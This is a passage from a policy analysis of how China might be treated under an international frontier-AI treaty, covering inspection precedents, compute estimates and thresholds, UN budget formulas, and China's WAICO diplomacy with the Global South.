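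Incidents are difficult to verify because inspectors cannot easily prove that nothing happened. Inspectors would depend partly on victims, security companies and employees to reveal what a developer had hidden. If thieves copied a model's weights, only the developer might know, so protecting whistleblowers could be as useful as any verification device.

If governments signed a treaty soon, they could check compliance using satellite images, chip records, interviews and visits. They could not yet rely on automatic monitoring of what the chips were doing.

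### Capacity and secrecy

Lack of capacity would be a poor reason for China to report less about frontier AI. China told Japan that its emissions data were late because it had so many sources to count, but very few Chinese companies train frontier models. These companies know roughly how much compute a large training run uses because compute is one of their biggest costs. The government could require them to report it, as Chinese regulators already require companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public.

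China could make a better case for flexibility on some safety tests, because testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists who are scarce everywhere. A shortage of testers would justify sharing expertise or allowing more time, but China could still declare that a model existed.

The objections China raised in Copenhagen would be more serious for AI than they were for climate. A full list of China's chips would show the United States how well American export controls were working, and might identify companies that had evaded them. Visits to data centres could expose military work, and repeating part of a training run could reveal a company's methods. American companies and intelligence agencies would have similar worries about Chinese inspectors.

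An AI treaty that copied the Paris rule on flexibility would make this problem harder to solve. A government could claim to lack capacity when it wanted to keep something secret, and reviewers would have to accept the explanation. A better treaty would let governments raise secrecy concerns openly and negotiate how inspectors could check a fact without seeing everything related to it. For example, inspectors might confirm how much compute a training run used without taking a copy of the model.

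### Inspections that China has accepted

China accepts some intrusive inspections. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984, and its safeguards agreement, which provides for the agency to check nuclear material, took effect in 1989. China gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, and the agency can choose which ones to inspect. In 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information.

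But China's nuclear safeguards are voluntary and narrow. China decides which facilities to list and can remove them, and the IAEA has selected only a few of those listed. The agreement does not cover China's weapons programme. China has also stopped publishing annual figures for its civilian plutonium, and the last ones were for the end of 2016.

The other four nuclear-weapon states also have voluntary agreements, while countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. China gets lighter inspections because it is a nuclear-weapon state, not because it is a developing country. An AI treaty designed the same way would put the weakest checks on the United States and China, which have the most capable AI models.

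The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. China ratified it in 1997 and has the same basic inspection duties as the United States. Members must declare every plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain chemicals with both industrial and military uses. International inspectors can visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. The thresholds are the same for rich and poor countries.

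Inspectors have made hundreds of visits to China under the convention, some to ordinary chemical factories and others to places where Japanese forces abandoned chemical weapons in the Second World War. China therefore has long experience of admitting foreign inspectors to industrial sites and protecting commercial secrets during their visits.

Most of these visits are to sites that China has declared. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious undeclared site in another country, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The United States is wary of inspectors too, and its law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

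China also had less to lose from chemical inspections than it would from AI inspections. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it said it no longer had chemical weapons, whereas it considers AI important to both its economy and its armed forces. Chemical inspectors can take samples and look for traces of a banned substance, but the best evidence of a training run is in computer records that the developer controls. China's record makes it plausible that it would admit inspectors to declared data centres, but is little evidence of whether it would let them search for secret ones.

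### What an AI treaty could relax

A treaty could safely be flexible about some kinds of reporting. Countries with small regulators could submit routine reports every two years instead of every year, use simpler forms or get help from foreign experts. China could provide some of that help. It has already held a workshop with the UN climate secretariat where participants shared their experience of preparing transparency reports (UNFCCC, *UN Climate Change and China hold first joint workshop on transparency capacity-building*).

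China could use some of this flexibility itself without much risk to others. It might need extra time to put old test results into a common format, or to train inspectors in provinces with new data centres. A deadline for each exception would prevent open-ended promises like those in China's climate report. Reviewers should also be able to ask whether a country still needs an exception.

The rules for declaring frontier training runs should not be flexible. China's climate report could leave out 2022 because one missing year makes little difference to a problem that builds up over decades. Finke estimates that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, so a report on a training run from three years earlier would come too late to serve as a warning. Governments would need to know about a run before it started or soon afterwards, and about serious incidents within days.

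The threshold for declaring a run should be an absolute amount of compute, the same in every country. If each country could leave out runs below a certain percentage of its total compute, the countries with the most compute could hide the largest runs. The climate rules avoid this problem for small emission sources by setting a limit in tonnes.

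## China's AI standing in total and per person

China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, second only to the United States. With 1.4 billion people, it has about a thirtieth as much per person as the United States. A treaty would treat China as a leading power if it used the total, but as a developing country if it used the per-person figure.

### Five countries compared

The table compares China and the United States with India, which has slightly more people than China but far less AI, and with two small, rich countries where people use AI heavily. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same number of calculations per second. Many figures are rounded, and dashes mark missing comparable data.

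| | China | United States | India | UAE | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.41 billion | 342 million | 1.46 billion | 11.3 million | 6.1 million |
| AI compute, H100-equivalents | 2 million | 14 million | – | – | – |
| Per 1,000 people | 1.4 | 42 | – | – | – |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Per 10 million people | 0.2 | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | – | – | – |
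| Per person | $9 | $836 | – | – | – |
| AI users aged 15–64, early 2026 | 160 million | 70 million | 150 million | 7 million | 3 million |
| Share of that age group | 16.4% | 31.3% | 15.4% (Global South average) | 70.1% | 63.4% |
| National income | $20 trillion | $28 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Per person | $14,230 | $84,000 | $2,650 | $50,000 | $75,000 |

The compute totals combine two estimates. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. Epoch AI, the research group where You works, uses customs and production records in *Geopolitics of AI* to estimate where chips have gone since 2022. It puts 72 per cent of the compute in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American lead is growing. The United States received 78 per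 cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that reports Epoch's figures.

The count of notable models comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch's staff pick the models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations, and credit each one to the countries where its authors' institutions are based, so some models count twice. The count treats small models and the most powerful ones equally. India, the UAE and Singapore build models, but none was among the seven countries with a model in the world's top 200, according to Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report*.

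Private investment makes China look weakest, at about 1 per cent of the American amount per person, but it leaves out much of the money that pays for Chinese AI. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* points out that state guidance funds complicate the comparison. Large companies' spending on their own data centres also complicates it. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the biggest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and China's main technology companies about $102 billion, a ratio of about 7.5 to one, compared with 23 to one for total private investment.

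The adoption figures are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft starts with data from its own software and adjusts for other devices and internet access. This method works poorly for China because the company lacks consolidated data there, according to Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. China's official internet registry, CNNIC, which surveys people instead, reported 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, more than three times the number that Microsoft's percentage implies.

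In Microsoft's figures, China's AI adoption rate is slightly above the average for the Global South and slightly below the world average of 17.8 per cent. The United States ranks only 21st. Adoption rates count people who use AI, many of whom use models built in another country.

The income figures use the World Bank's measure and are for 2025 for China and 2024 for the other countries. China's income per person is more than five times India's, so the two economies have little in common besides the size of their populations.

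### Compute that national totals miss

Epoch's totals are estimates of where chips ended up, and some chips reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China.

Epoch reached the estimate in two ways. It collected allegations in indictments and news reports of chips going missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by the volumes they appeared to handle. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch put at 10 to 80 per cent. Trade records also provide evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded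 only $0.6 billion of exports.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the smuggling estimate leaves out. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. The rented chips came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, most of them in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative. If they are right, Chinese companies had access to about 6 million H100-equivalents in total, three times the figure in the table.

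Earlier estimates were lower. In April 2026, one ChinaTalk analyst added up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity and got about 2.7 million. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague worked backwards from the tasks that Chinese AI systems perform and got 2.8 million. The agreement between the two totals offers limited reassurance because the second assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10 per cent it would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent 1.9 million.

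China's share of the world's AI computing capacity also depends on the unit of measurement. Between 2022 and June 2026, China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average. Its share is about 11 per cent when measured by the electrical power the chips need, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. A treaty that counted chips would therefore put China's share almost twice as high as one that counted computing power.

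Data on individual sites have a different gap. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only systems researchers have verified. Voronoi (2025), by contrast, credits the UAE with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, a figure that exceeds You's estimate for the whole world and probably includes sites that haven't been built yet.

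A treaty would also have to choose between the country where a chip is, the country whose company owns it and the country whose company uses it. For a chip in Johor, these could be Malaysia, Singapore and China.

### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates of China's lag in AI models differ mainly because they measure different things.

The gap is smallest in user preference. On Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). That percentage means little because the zero point of Arena's rating scale is arbitrary. The scores were 1,503 and 1,464, and a 39-point lead on this scale means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Both models can answer many of the users' questions well,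 so the votes are a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks.

Other estimates measure the lag in months, as the time since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. Microsoft's 2025 report put it at less than six months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more recently estimated about 6.5 months, according to Heffernan. Finke's figure is seven months.

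According to Heffernan, the institute's reasoning starts with a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute. By itself, this would put Chinese models about 13 months behind, or just over three months for each doubling. The institute thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lag through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American companies prevented distillation, the lag could double without any change in China's compute.

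The gap may be larger for dangerous capabilities. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. The assessment covers only one model and one kind of danger, but it is more relevant to frontier obligations than the vote on Arena because governments would want developers to test for such capabilities.

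ChinaTalk estimates how much later China's compute supply will reach a given level because of a new American rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimate does not measure how far China is behind the United States. ChinaTalk expects the gap between the two countries' models to be narrower than the gap in their compute, because a developer that is behind can copy methods that others have already paid to discover.

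The comparisons between models leave out those that companies have not released. They are also of little use for estimating how long China's laboratories would take to develop a particular dangerous capability. With a lag of six or seven months, a capability that worries American testers in January could be present in Chinese models by August.

### A per-person limit on compute

The Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person was about a fifth of what the average American consumed in 1989. An AI treaty could copy this by giving lighter duties to developing countries with less than a fifth of the American level of compute per person. That threshold would be about 8 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people.

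| | Compute at which a country reaches the limit | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7 million | Far above, with 14 million |
| China | 11.2 million | Far below, with 2 million |
| India | 11.7 million | Far below |
| UAE | 90,000 | Above once it runs about 200 megawatts of AI chips |
| Singapore | 49,000 | Above with one large data centre |

China could increase its compute more than fivefold and still qualify. It would then have more than half as much compute as the whole world had in May 2026. Even if Chinese companies already had access to 6 million H100-equivalents, China would be at about half the limit.

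India must be below the limit, whatever its exact total, because the limit would allow it almost 12 million H100-equivalents. The United States and China hold about 82 per cent of the world's compute, which leaves fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents for all other countries combined.

The small countries would reach the limit quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its chips. One such site would put Singapore over the limit, and slightly more than one would put the UAE over. China could build more than 100 others before reaching the limit. The first phase of the Stargate site planned for Abu Dhabi is 200 megawatts, which would put the UAE over even if the chips were no more efficient than Huawei's.

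Malaysia would have a worse problem, because it would lose its lighter duties over chips that Chinese companies use, while China kept its lighter duties. ChinaTalk links sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam to Chinese tenants. These sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, nearly all of them in Johor. Malaysia has about 35 million people, so the Johor sites alone would give it nearly 20 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people.

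### A limit on national totals

If the treaty instead gave full duties to any country with at least 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5 per cent of the world's stock, the United States and China would both be above the threshold. China would be above it even if smuggled chips were excluded, since Epoch's figures imply that it had more than 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025.

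India, the UAE and Singapore would probably be below the threshold, although a single project could put a country above it. Epoch estimates that the Horinger site has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. That makes Colossus 2 equivalent to nearly 1.2 million H100s. If the UAE built a data centre that large, it would have the same duties as China, regardless of its population.

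This limit puts the two main AI powers in one group, but it can miss a dangerous model in a smaller country. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If all the chips at Horinger could work on one training run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would reach that number in about five weeks. Singapore could reach it in about two months without exceeding even the per-person limit. A country's total therefore shows how many such models it could train or run, and applying a limit to each model shows whether it has trained one.

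### Sharing a benefit and containing a hazard

The case for counting per person is strongest when a treaty divides up something that everyone wants. For example, the atmosphere can absorb only so much carbon dioxide before the climate warms by a given amount. If people have an equal claim to that capacity, China's 1.4 billion people should get more of it than the 342 million in the United States. Setting the same limit for every country would give each person in a more populous country less because of where the borders run.

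Access to AI is a benefit of this kind. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes countries that lack the computing power, data and specialists to build systems for their own needs, and treats China as a notable exception. According to Microsoft, the gap in AI use between the Global North and South widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026. A fund that paid for computing power or training could reasonably use per-person measures, which would give China a claim, though a weaker one than India's.

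The danger from a single AI model does not depend on the population of the country that built it. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be equally dangerous whether its developer was in China or Singapore. A few companies train the most capable models, and the rest of the population adds nothing to the risk. Population might matter if each person added a little to the danger, as people's refrigerators once added to the damage to the ozone layer.

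China has a good reply on compute limits, because the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a medical service. A limit of 1 million H100-equivalents per country would allow 2.9 per 1,000 people in the United States, 0.7 in China and India, and more than 160 in Singapore. Such a limit would distribute the benefits of compute very unfairly. The ECNS commentary argues that "safety must be upheld, but so must the right to develop", and a low national ceiling would give developing countries reason to agree.

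The reply has less force against a limit on the compute used to train any one model. China could still buy as many chips as it wanted for running models below the limit. It would lose the advantage of a more powerful model, but so would every other country, and a larger population would not make the loss greater. If the United States had trained its best models before the limit took effect, China could still object that the limit kept it behind.

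Low compute per person is a very weak argument against duties to test models and report training runs, because these duties take no compute away from hospitals or schools. A country with low compute per person might need help with the costs, but its citizens would not lose their share of AI if its leading company told other governments about a training run.

National compute per person is also a poor measure of who benefits. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute and serve customers in many countries. Someone in India who uses an American chatbot may be using chips in Virginia that the table counts under the United States. The UAE and Singapore lead the world in AI adoption, although neither builds leading models. Governments that want to share the benefits fairly would do better to look at which AI services people can use and afford.

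Even so, a country's total compute matters for safety, because a government or company that can run thousands of copies of a dangerous model at once can do more with it. This might be a reason for a treaty to cover national totals as well as single training runs, and the argument about fair shares would apply to any limit on those totals.

### The UN budget scale

The United Nations has for decades combined total and per-person measures in its scale of assessments, which sets the percentage of the regular budget each member pays. The Multilateral Fund also uses this scale.

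The calculation starts with a country's average national income over recent years, less an allowance for foreign debt in poorer countries. If its income per person is below the world average, it gets a discount:

discount = 80% × (world average income per person − country's income per person) ÷ world average income per person

Countries above the average make up the difference. The scale also has a minimum rate of 0.001 per cent and a maximum of 22 per cent, which only the United States pays. The maximum for each of the least developed countries is 0.01 per cent.

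India's income per person, for example, is about a fifth of the world average, so the gap is 80 per cent and the discount is 64 per cent. India accounts for just over 3 per cent of world income but pays about 1.1 per cent of the budget.

China's share of the United Nations regular budget rose from about 1 per cent in 2000 to 15.254 per cent for 2022 to 2024 and 20.004 per cent for 2025 to 2027. The General Assembly reviews the scale of contributions every three years using new income figures, so China's share rose without a vote to reclassify it, although it still calls itself a developing country. The scale gives a discount to countries with low income per person, but China now gets little or no benefit from it because its income per person is close to the world average.

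The UN also considers a country's role when it divides up the peacekeeping budget. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge because of their special responsibility for peace, and they cannot get the discounts that lower-income countries receive. China's share of this budget is almost 24 per cent.

If governments used the regular scale to fund an international AI testing body with a budget of $100 million a year, the United States would owe $22 million, China $20 million and India about $1.1 million. Japan would owe nearly $7 million, although no Japanese model was in Microsoft's top 200. If the scale were based on compute instead of national income, China's share would fall to about 10 per cent and the American share would rise to about 72 per cent unless the treaty capped it. China would get no low-income discount under either version, so it would save far more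 by switching the scale to compute than by insisting that it was still a developing country.

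## China and the Global South in AI diplomacy

China argues that developing countries should have more say in how the world governs AI. In most of its AI diplomacy, it presents itself as the country that will help them gain that say, and only sometimes as a developing country itself. The 2023 text on which this policy rests calls for equal rights and aid, but not for the lighter duties that China has defended in trade, climate and ozone talks.

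### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai speech

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a risk-based testing system and for AI that stays under human control and that others can audit and trace. It opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back other countries' AI, a complaint about American chip controls. The initiative also calls for a stronger voice for developing countries in AI governance, and for cooperation and aid to narrow the gaps in technology and in the capacity to regulate it, but it does not specify whether China would give or receive this aid. It supports talks within the United Nations on an international AI body.

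In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution was easy to support because it is not binding and does not require any government to contribute a specific sum or adopt any rule for its own laboratories.

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, finds that global AI governance has since been moving from principles towards capacity building and projects. China's contributions as a provider include open-source models, training, digital infrastructure and industrial uses of AI.

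A month later, the General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This time China was on the side of the countries making requests. Iraq's delegate spoke for the "Group of 77 and China", the main bloc of developing countries, whose name reflects China's habit of working with the group without counting itself a full member. He asked for fair access to AI and a full role for developing countries in governing it, according to the Xinhua reporter 潘 (2025) in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*. The first dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings.

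The same month, on 17 July, Xi opened the next World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he presented the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as China's answer to a call from the Global South. It describes China as "a global leader in AI development" and values its core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025.

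Foreign Minister Wang Yi had used similar language the evening before. He told his Pakistani counterpart that China was acting as a "responsible major country" so that all countries, especially those of the Global South, could benefit equally from AI (吳 (2026), in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*). At the UN in September 2025, Premier Li Qiang had called China "a responsible major developing country" when he announced that it would give up new benefits at the WTO. Wang's omission of "developing" fits the way China talks about AI, though its absence from one conversation is not a change of policy.

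### Equal rights and unequal duties

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries in developing and governing AI. It does not mention common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle behind China's lighter duties in climate treaties, and equal rules would be hard to reconcile with that principle. An American negotiator who wanted China to accept the same testing duties as the United States could cite the call for equal rules.

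China could reasonably answer that the phrase comes in a paragraph about developing countries' representation. There it seems to mean that powerful countries should not write rules that shut others out. That demand is about who gets to develop and govern AI, and it leaves open how much each country should have to do about the risks.

The initiative sets higher expectations for some countries than for others only on military AI, which all countries, "especially major powers", should develop and use cautiously and responsibly. The distinction depends on a country's power, not its income, so China would be among those with greater responsibility. But this is only one sentence about military restraint, and China might well refuse to extend the idea to civilian models.

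The framework that World Internet Conference experts published in 2025 also emphasizes equality. It has a section on ensuring that all countries can develop and use AI equally, and a separate chapter on the responsibilities of AI stakeholders.

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan 2026), another Fudan study, comes closer to CBDR. It recommends "phased governance pathways" for countries with little capacity, which would presumably take on rules as they became able to apply them. Like CBDR, this approach ties obligations to capacity, but it does not tie them to responsibility for causing the problem.

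In a study for the Chinese government's main AI conference, Cai and Guan, two scholars at a leading Chinese university, define the Global South, for the purposes of AI, as the countries outside the core of the AI supply chain, infrastructure and rule-making. They in effect leave China out, grouping it with the United States and the European Union as a source of outside frameworks, which can help Southern governments but also put pressure on them to choose. Their definition describes the AI industry, not China's legal status. But anyone arguing that China needs lighter duties because it lacks capacity would have to explain why Chinese experts put it in the core.

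Beijing's preference for an equal right to develop AI over common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) may be partly practical. CBDR would probably give China heavy duties in frontier AI. An equal right to develop AI carries no such risk, and it also supports China's case against chip controls.

### What WAICO is

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China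 launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these functions sets obligations on frontier AI.

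WAICO's Council makes decisions and can admit observers, and its Secretariat carries out those decisions, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European standards project in China. The voting rules are less clear. A commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) said companies would have voting rights and countries could join in tiers and phases, with room to adapt standards to national conditions. The commentary appeared a year before the signing, and the foreign ministry's account of the signed agreement doesn't mention company voting rights or phased, tiered membership.

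As CGTN described them, the tiers would have rewarded commitment to shared standards, so a country's place would not have depended on its income. China would have found it hard to ask for a lower tier in an organisation it had founded.

Little is known about how WAICO will work or who will pay for it, according to one analyst in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. China will probably cover much of the early cost as host. A formula for later contributions would show whether the members treat China as a rich country, a large one or a developing one.

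Reports disagree on whether the 29 original signatories include China. The confusion comes from the ministry's statement, which mentions Wang Yi's signature and then those of "representatives of 29 countries". But China is one of the 29 names in the full list that the car and technology site Supercar Blondie printed in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, so it signed with 28 others. The list also matches the regional totals that The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* took from Reuters. It has ten African countries, and it has twelve Asian ones only if China is counted.

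Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) on 6 November, in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and promised to push ahead with getting the organisation running, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. WAICO was still mostly at the planning stage almost four months after the ceremony.

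Of the first 37 signatories to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), only China develops models near the frontier. A WAICO rule on such models would in practice bind China but not the United States. Beijing has little reason to want that, so WAICO is more likely to deal with standards and training.

### China's pledges

China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres and open models. If the 1,000 training places a year all went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27. If they were shared among the more than 130 countries in the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight. Seven newly trained officials would make a noticeable difference to a small regulator, but they could not build a national AI industry. Brazil plans to spend 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, on AI over four years.

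China ran AI workshops for officials from developing countries in Shanghai in 2024 and in Beijing in 2025. At the 2026 conference, Fudan University announced a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*. These efforts are modest, and attendance figures would not show whether they worked. Cai and Guan suggest the harder test of whether a government can evaluate models itself, regulate what it buys, build its own datasets and get computing power.

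China has delivered open models more clearly than any other part of its offer, although private companies supplied them. Yao reports that a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and the open models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A Malaysian laboratory has adapted models from another Chinese company, Z.ai, for the country's national AI platform. These projects gave Chinese companies a foothold in Malaysia's market while providing the country with technology it can run and modify at home.

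Malaysia also has far more data centres than most developing countries. A free model is of limited use to a government that has nothing to run it on. Cai and Guan put the number of data centres in all of Africa at about 260, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. (The same count gives China only 369, which shows how little the number of buildings reveals, since China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute.)

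Open models also create a problem for a frontier treaty. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so a duty to secure the weights of the most dangerous models would stop companies from releasing those models openly. China could then object, with some justification, that the treaty was taking a useful technology away from poor countries. The objection would be weaker if the duty covered only the few models that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities, because developing countries could still use the rest.

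All of these offers are voluntary, like China's climate finance. They would still make it awkward for China to ask for money from a fund under an AI treaty, since it already presents itself as a donor.

### A divided Global South

China can speak for the Global South on AI only as far as the countries in it want the same things. Cai and Guan think they want rather different things, and sort them by capability and priorities into four types:

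| Type | Main examples | Presence among WAICO's first 37 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | 13 of 55 African Union members |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | 7 of 11 ASEAN members |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | Brazil only |
| External-embedding, meaning reliant on rules from regional and global bodies | Pacific and Caribbean islands | Cuba and Dominica |

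WAICO drew its strongest support from Southeast Asia, near China, and its weakest from the countries most able to make their own rules. Of the countries that stayed out, India does the most damage to any claim that WAICO speaks for the developing world, because India has nearly as strong a claim itself. It hosted an AI summit in 2026 that focused on development and investment, and it is building datasets in more than 22 of its languages.

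Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for the Global South, which lacked computing power, talent and data. Chinese officials say much the same, but India wants to make the case itself. The Indian magazine Outlook Business was unenthusiastic about the Chinese proposal. Its article *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* called it a test of whether Beijing could turn its economic weight into lasting influence over the rules.

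Brazil signed, but its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has criticised the big technology companies that monopolise AI, and Brazil is funding its own AI programme. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was much warmer and told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution.

African governments have looked for help with AI in several places, and China seems to be one useful partner among others. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion African AI fund, with money from governments, companies and charities. South Africa used its G20 presidency that year to plan five AI innovation centres across the continent, then joined WAICO in 2026.

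Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become a "third pole" in AI governance soon. They expect looser cooperation on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. Most of these concern access, and a country can press for cheaper computing power without caring how much testing Chinese laboratories must do. In Nairobi in 2023, other developing countries defended China's developing-country status under the Montreal Protocol partly because they feared losing their own. They don't have that reason to defend China's status in AI diplomacy, because no AI treaty has given them such a status.

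### Solidarity, influence and markets

Yao describes China's AI diplomacy as supplying international public goods, turning AI from a resource that a few countries and companies control into one that many can use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave this view some support in Shanghai, where he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. In a study published the same month, Cai and Guan give less weight to representation, noting that it is easy to get developing countries onto a list of signatories.

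The opposing view is that China wants influence. The US State Department has warned that Beijing could export "techno-authoritarian governance", a charge that CGTN dismissed as reflexive. Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, also saw WAICO as a sign that China wants to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. In the CEIAS collection, one analyst thinks China's bid for leadership has so far been more aspirational than effective, but that ignoring it would harm Europe. Another thinks outsiders focus too much on WAICO's role in setting norms, when Chinese officials talk at least as much about development.

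Both readings can be true. If WAICO's members adopt standards that suit Chinese chips and models, a ministry in a poor country may get a cheaper system that works with its neighbours' systems, and Chinese companies will get customers who would find it expensive to leave. Solidarity and commercial interest conflict over how expensive leaving should be. Cai and Guan recommend that developing countries include clauses in their agreements with foreign partners to prevent lock-in to one supplier. Chinese companies, like American ones, would have to accept these clauses, and their willingness to do so would be better evidence of Beijing's motives than Xi's statements in Shanghai.

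## China among the leading AI powers

China could enter an AI agreement as one of a few leading powers, with special duties and more say over the rules, or as a developing country with lighter duties. It could also be a leading power in one part of the agreement and a developing country in another. Beijing has not said which it would prefer, so most of the evidence of its preference comes from its behavior in talks on frontier risks.

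### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain hosted the first international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Britain's decision to invite China as controversial. China attended and signed a declaration with the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. The declaration created no binding duties, so it did not set lighter ones for any country.

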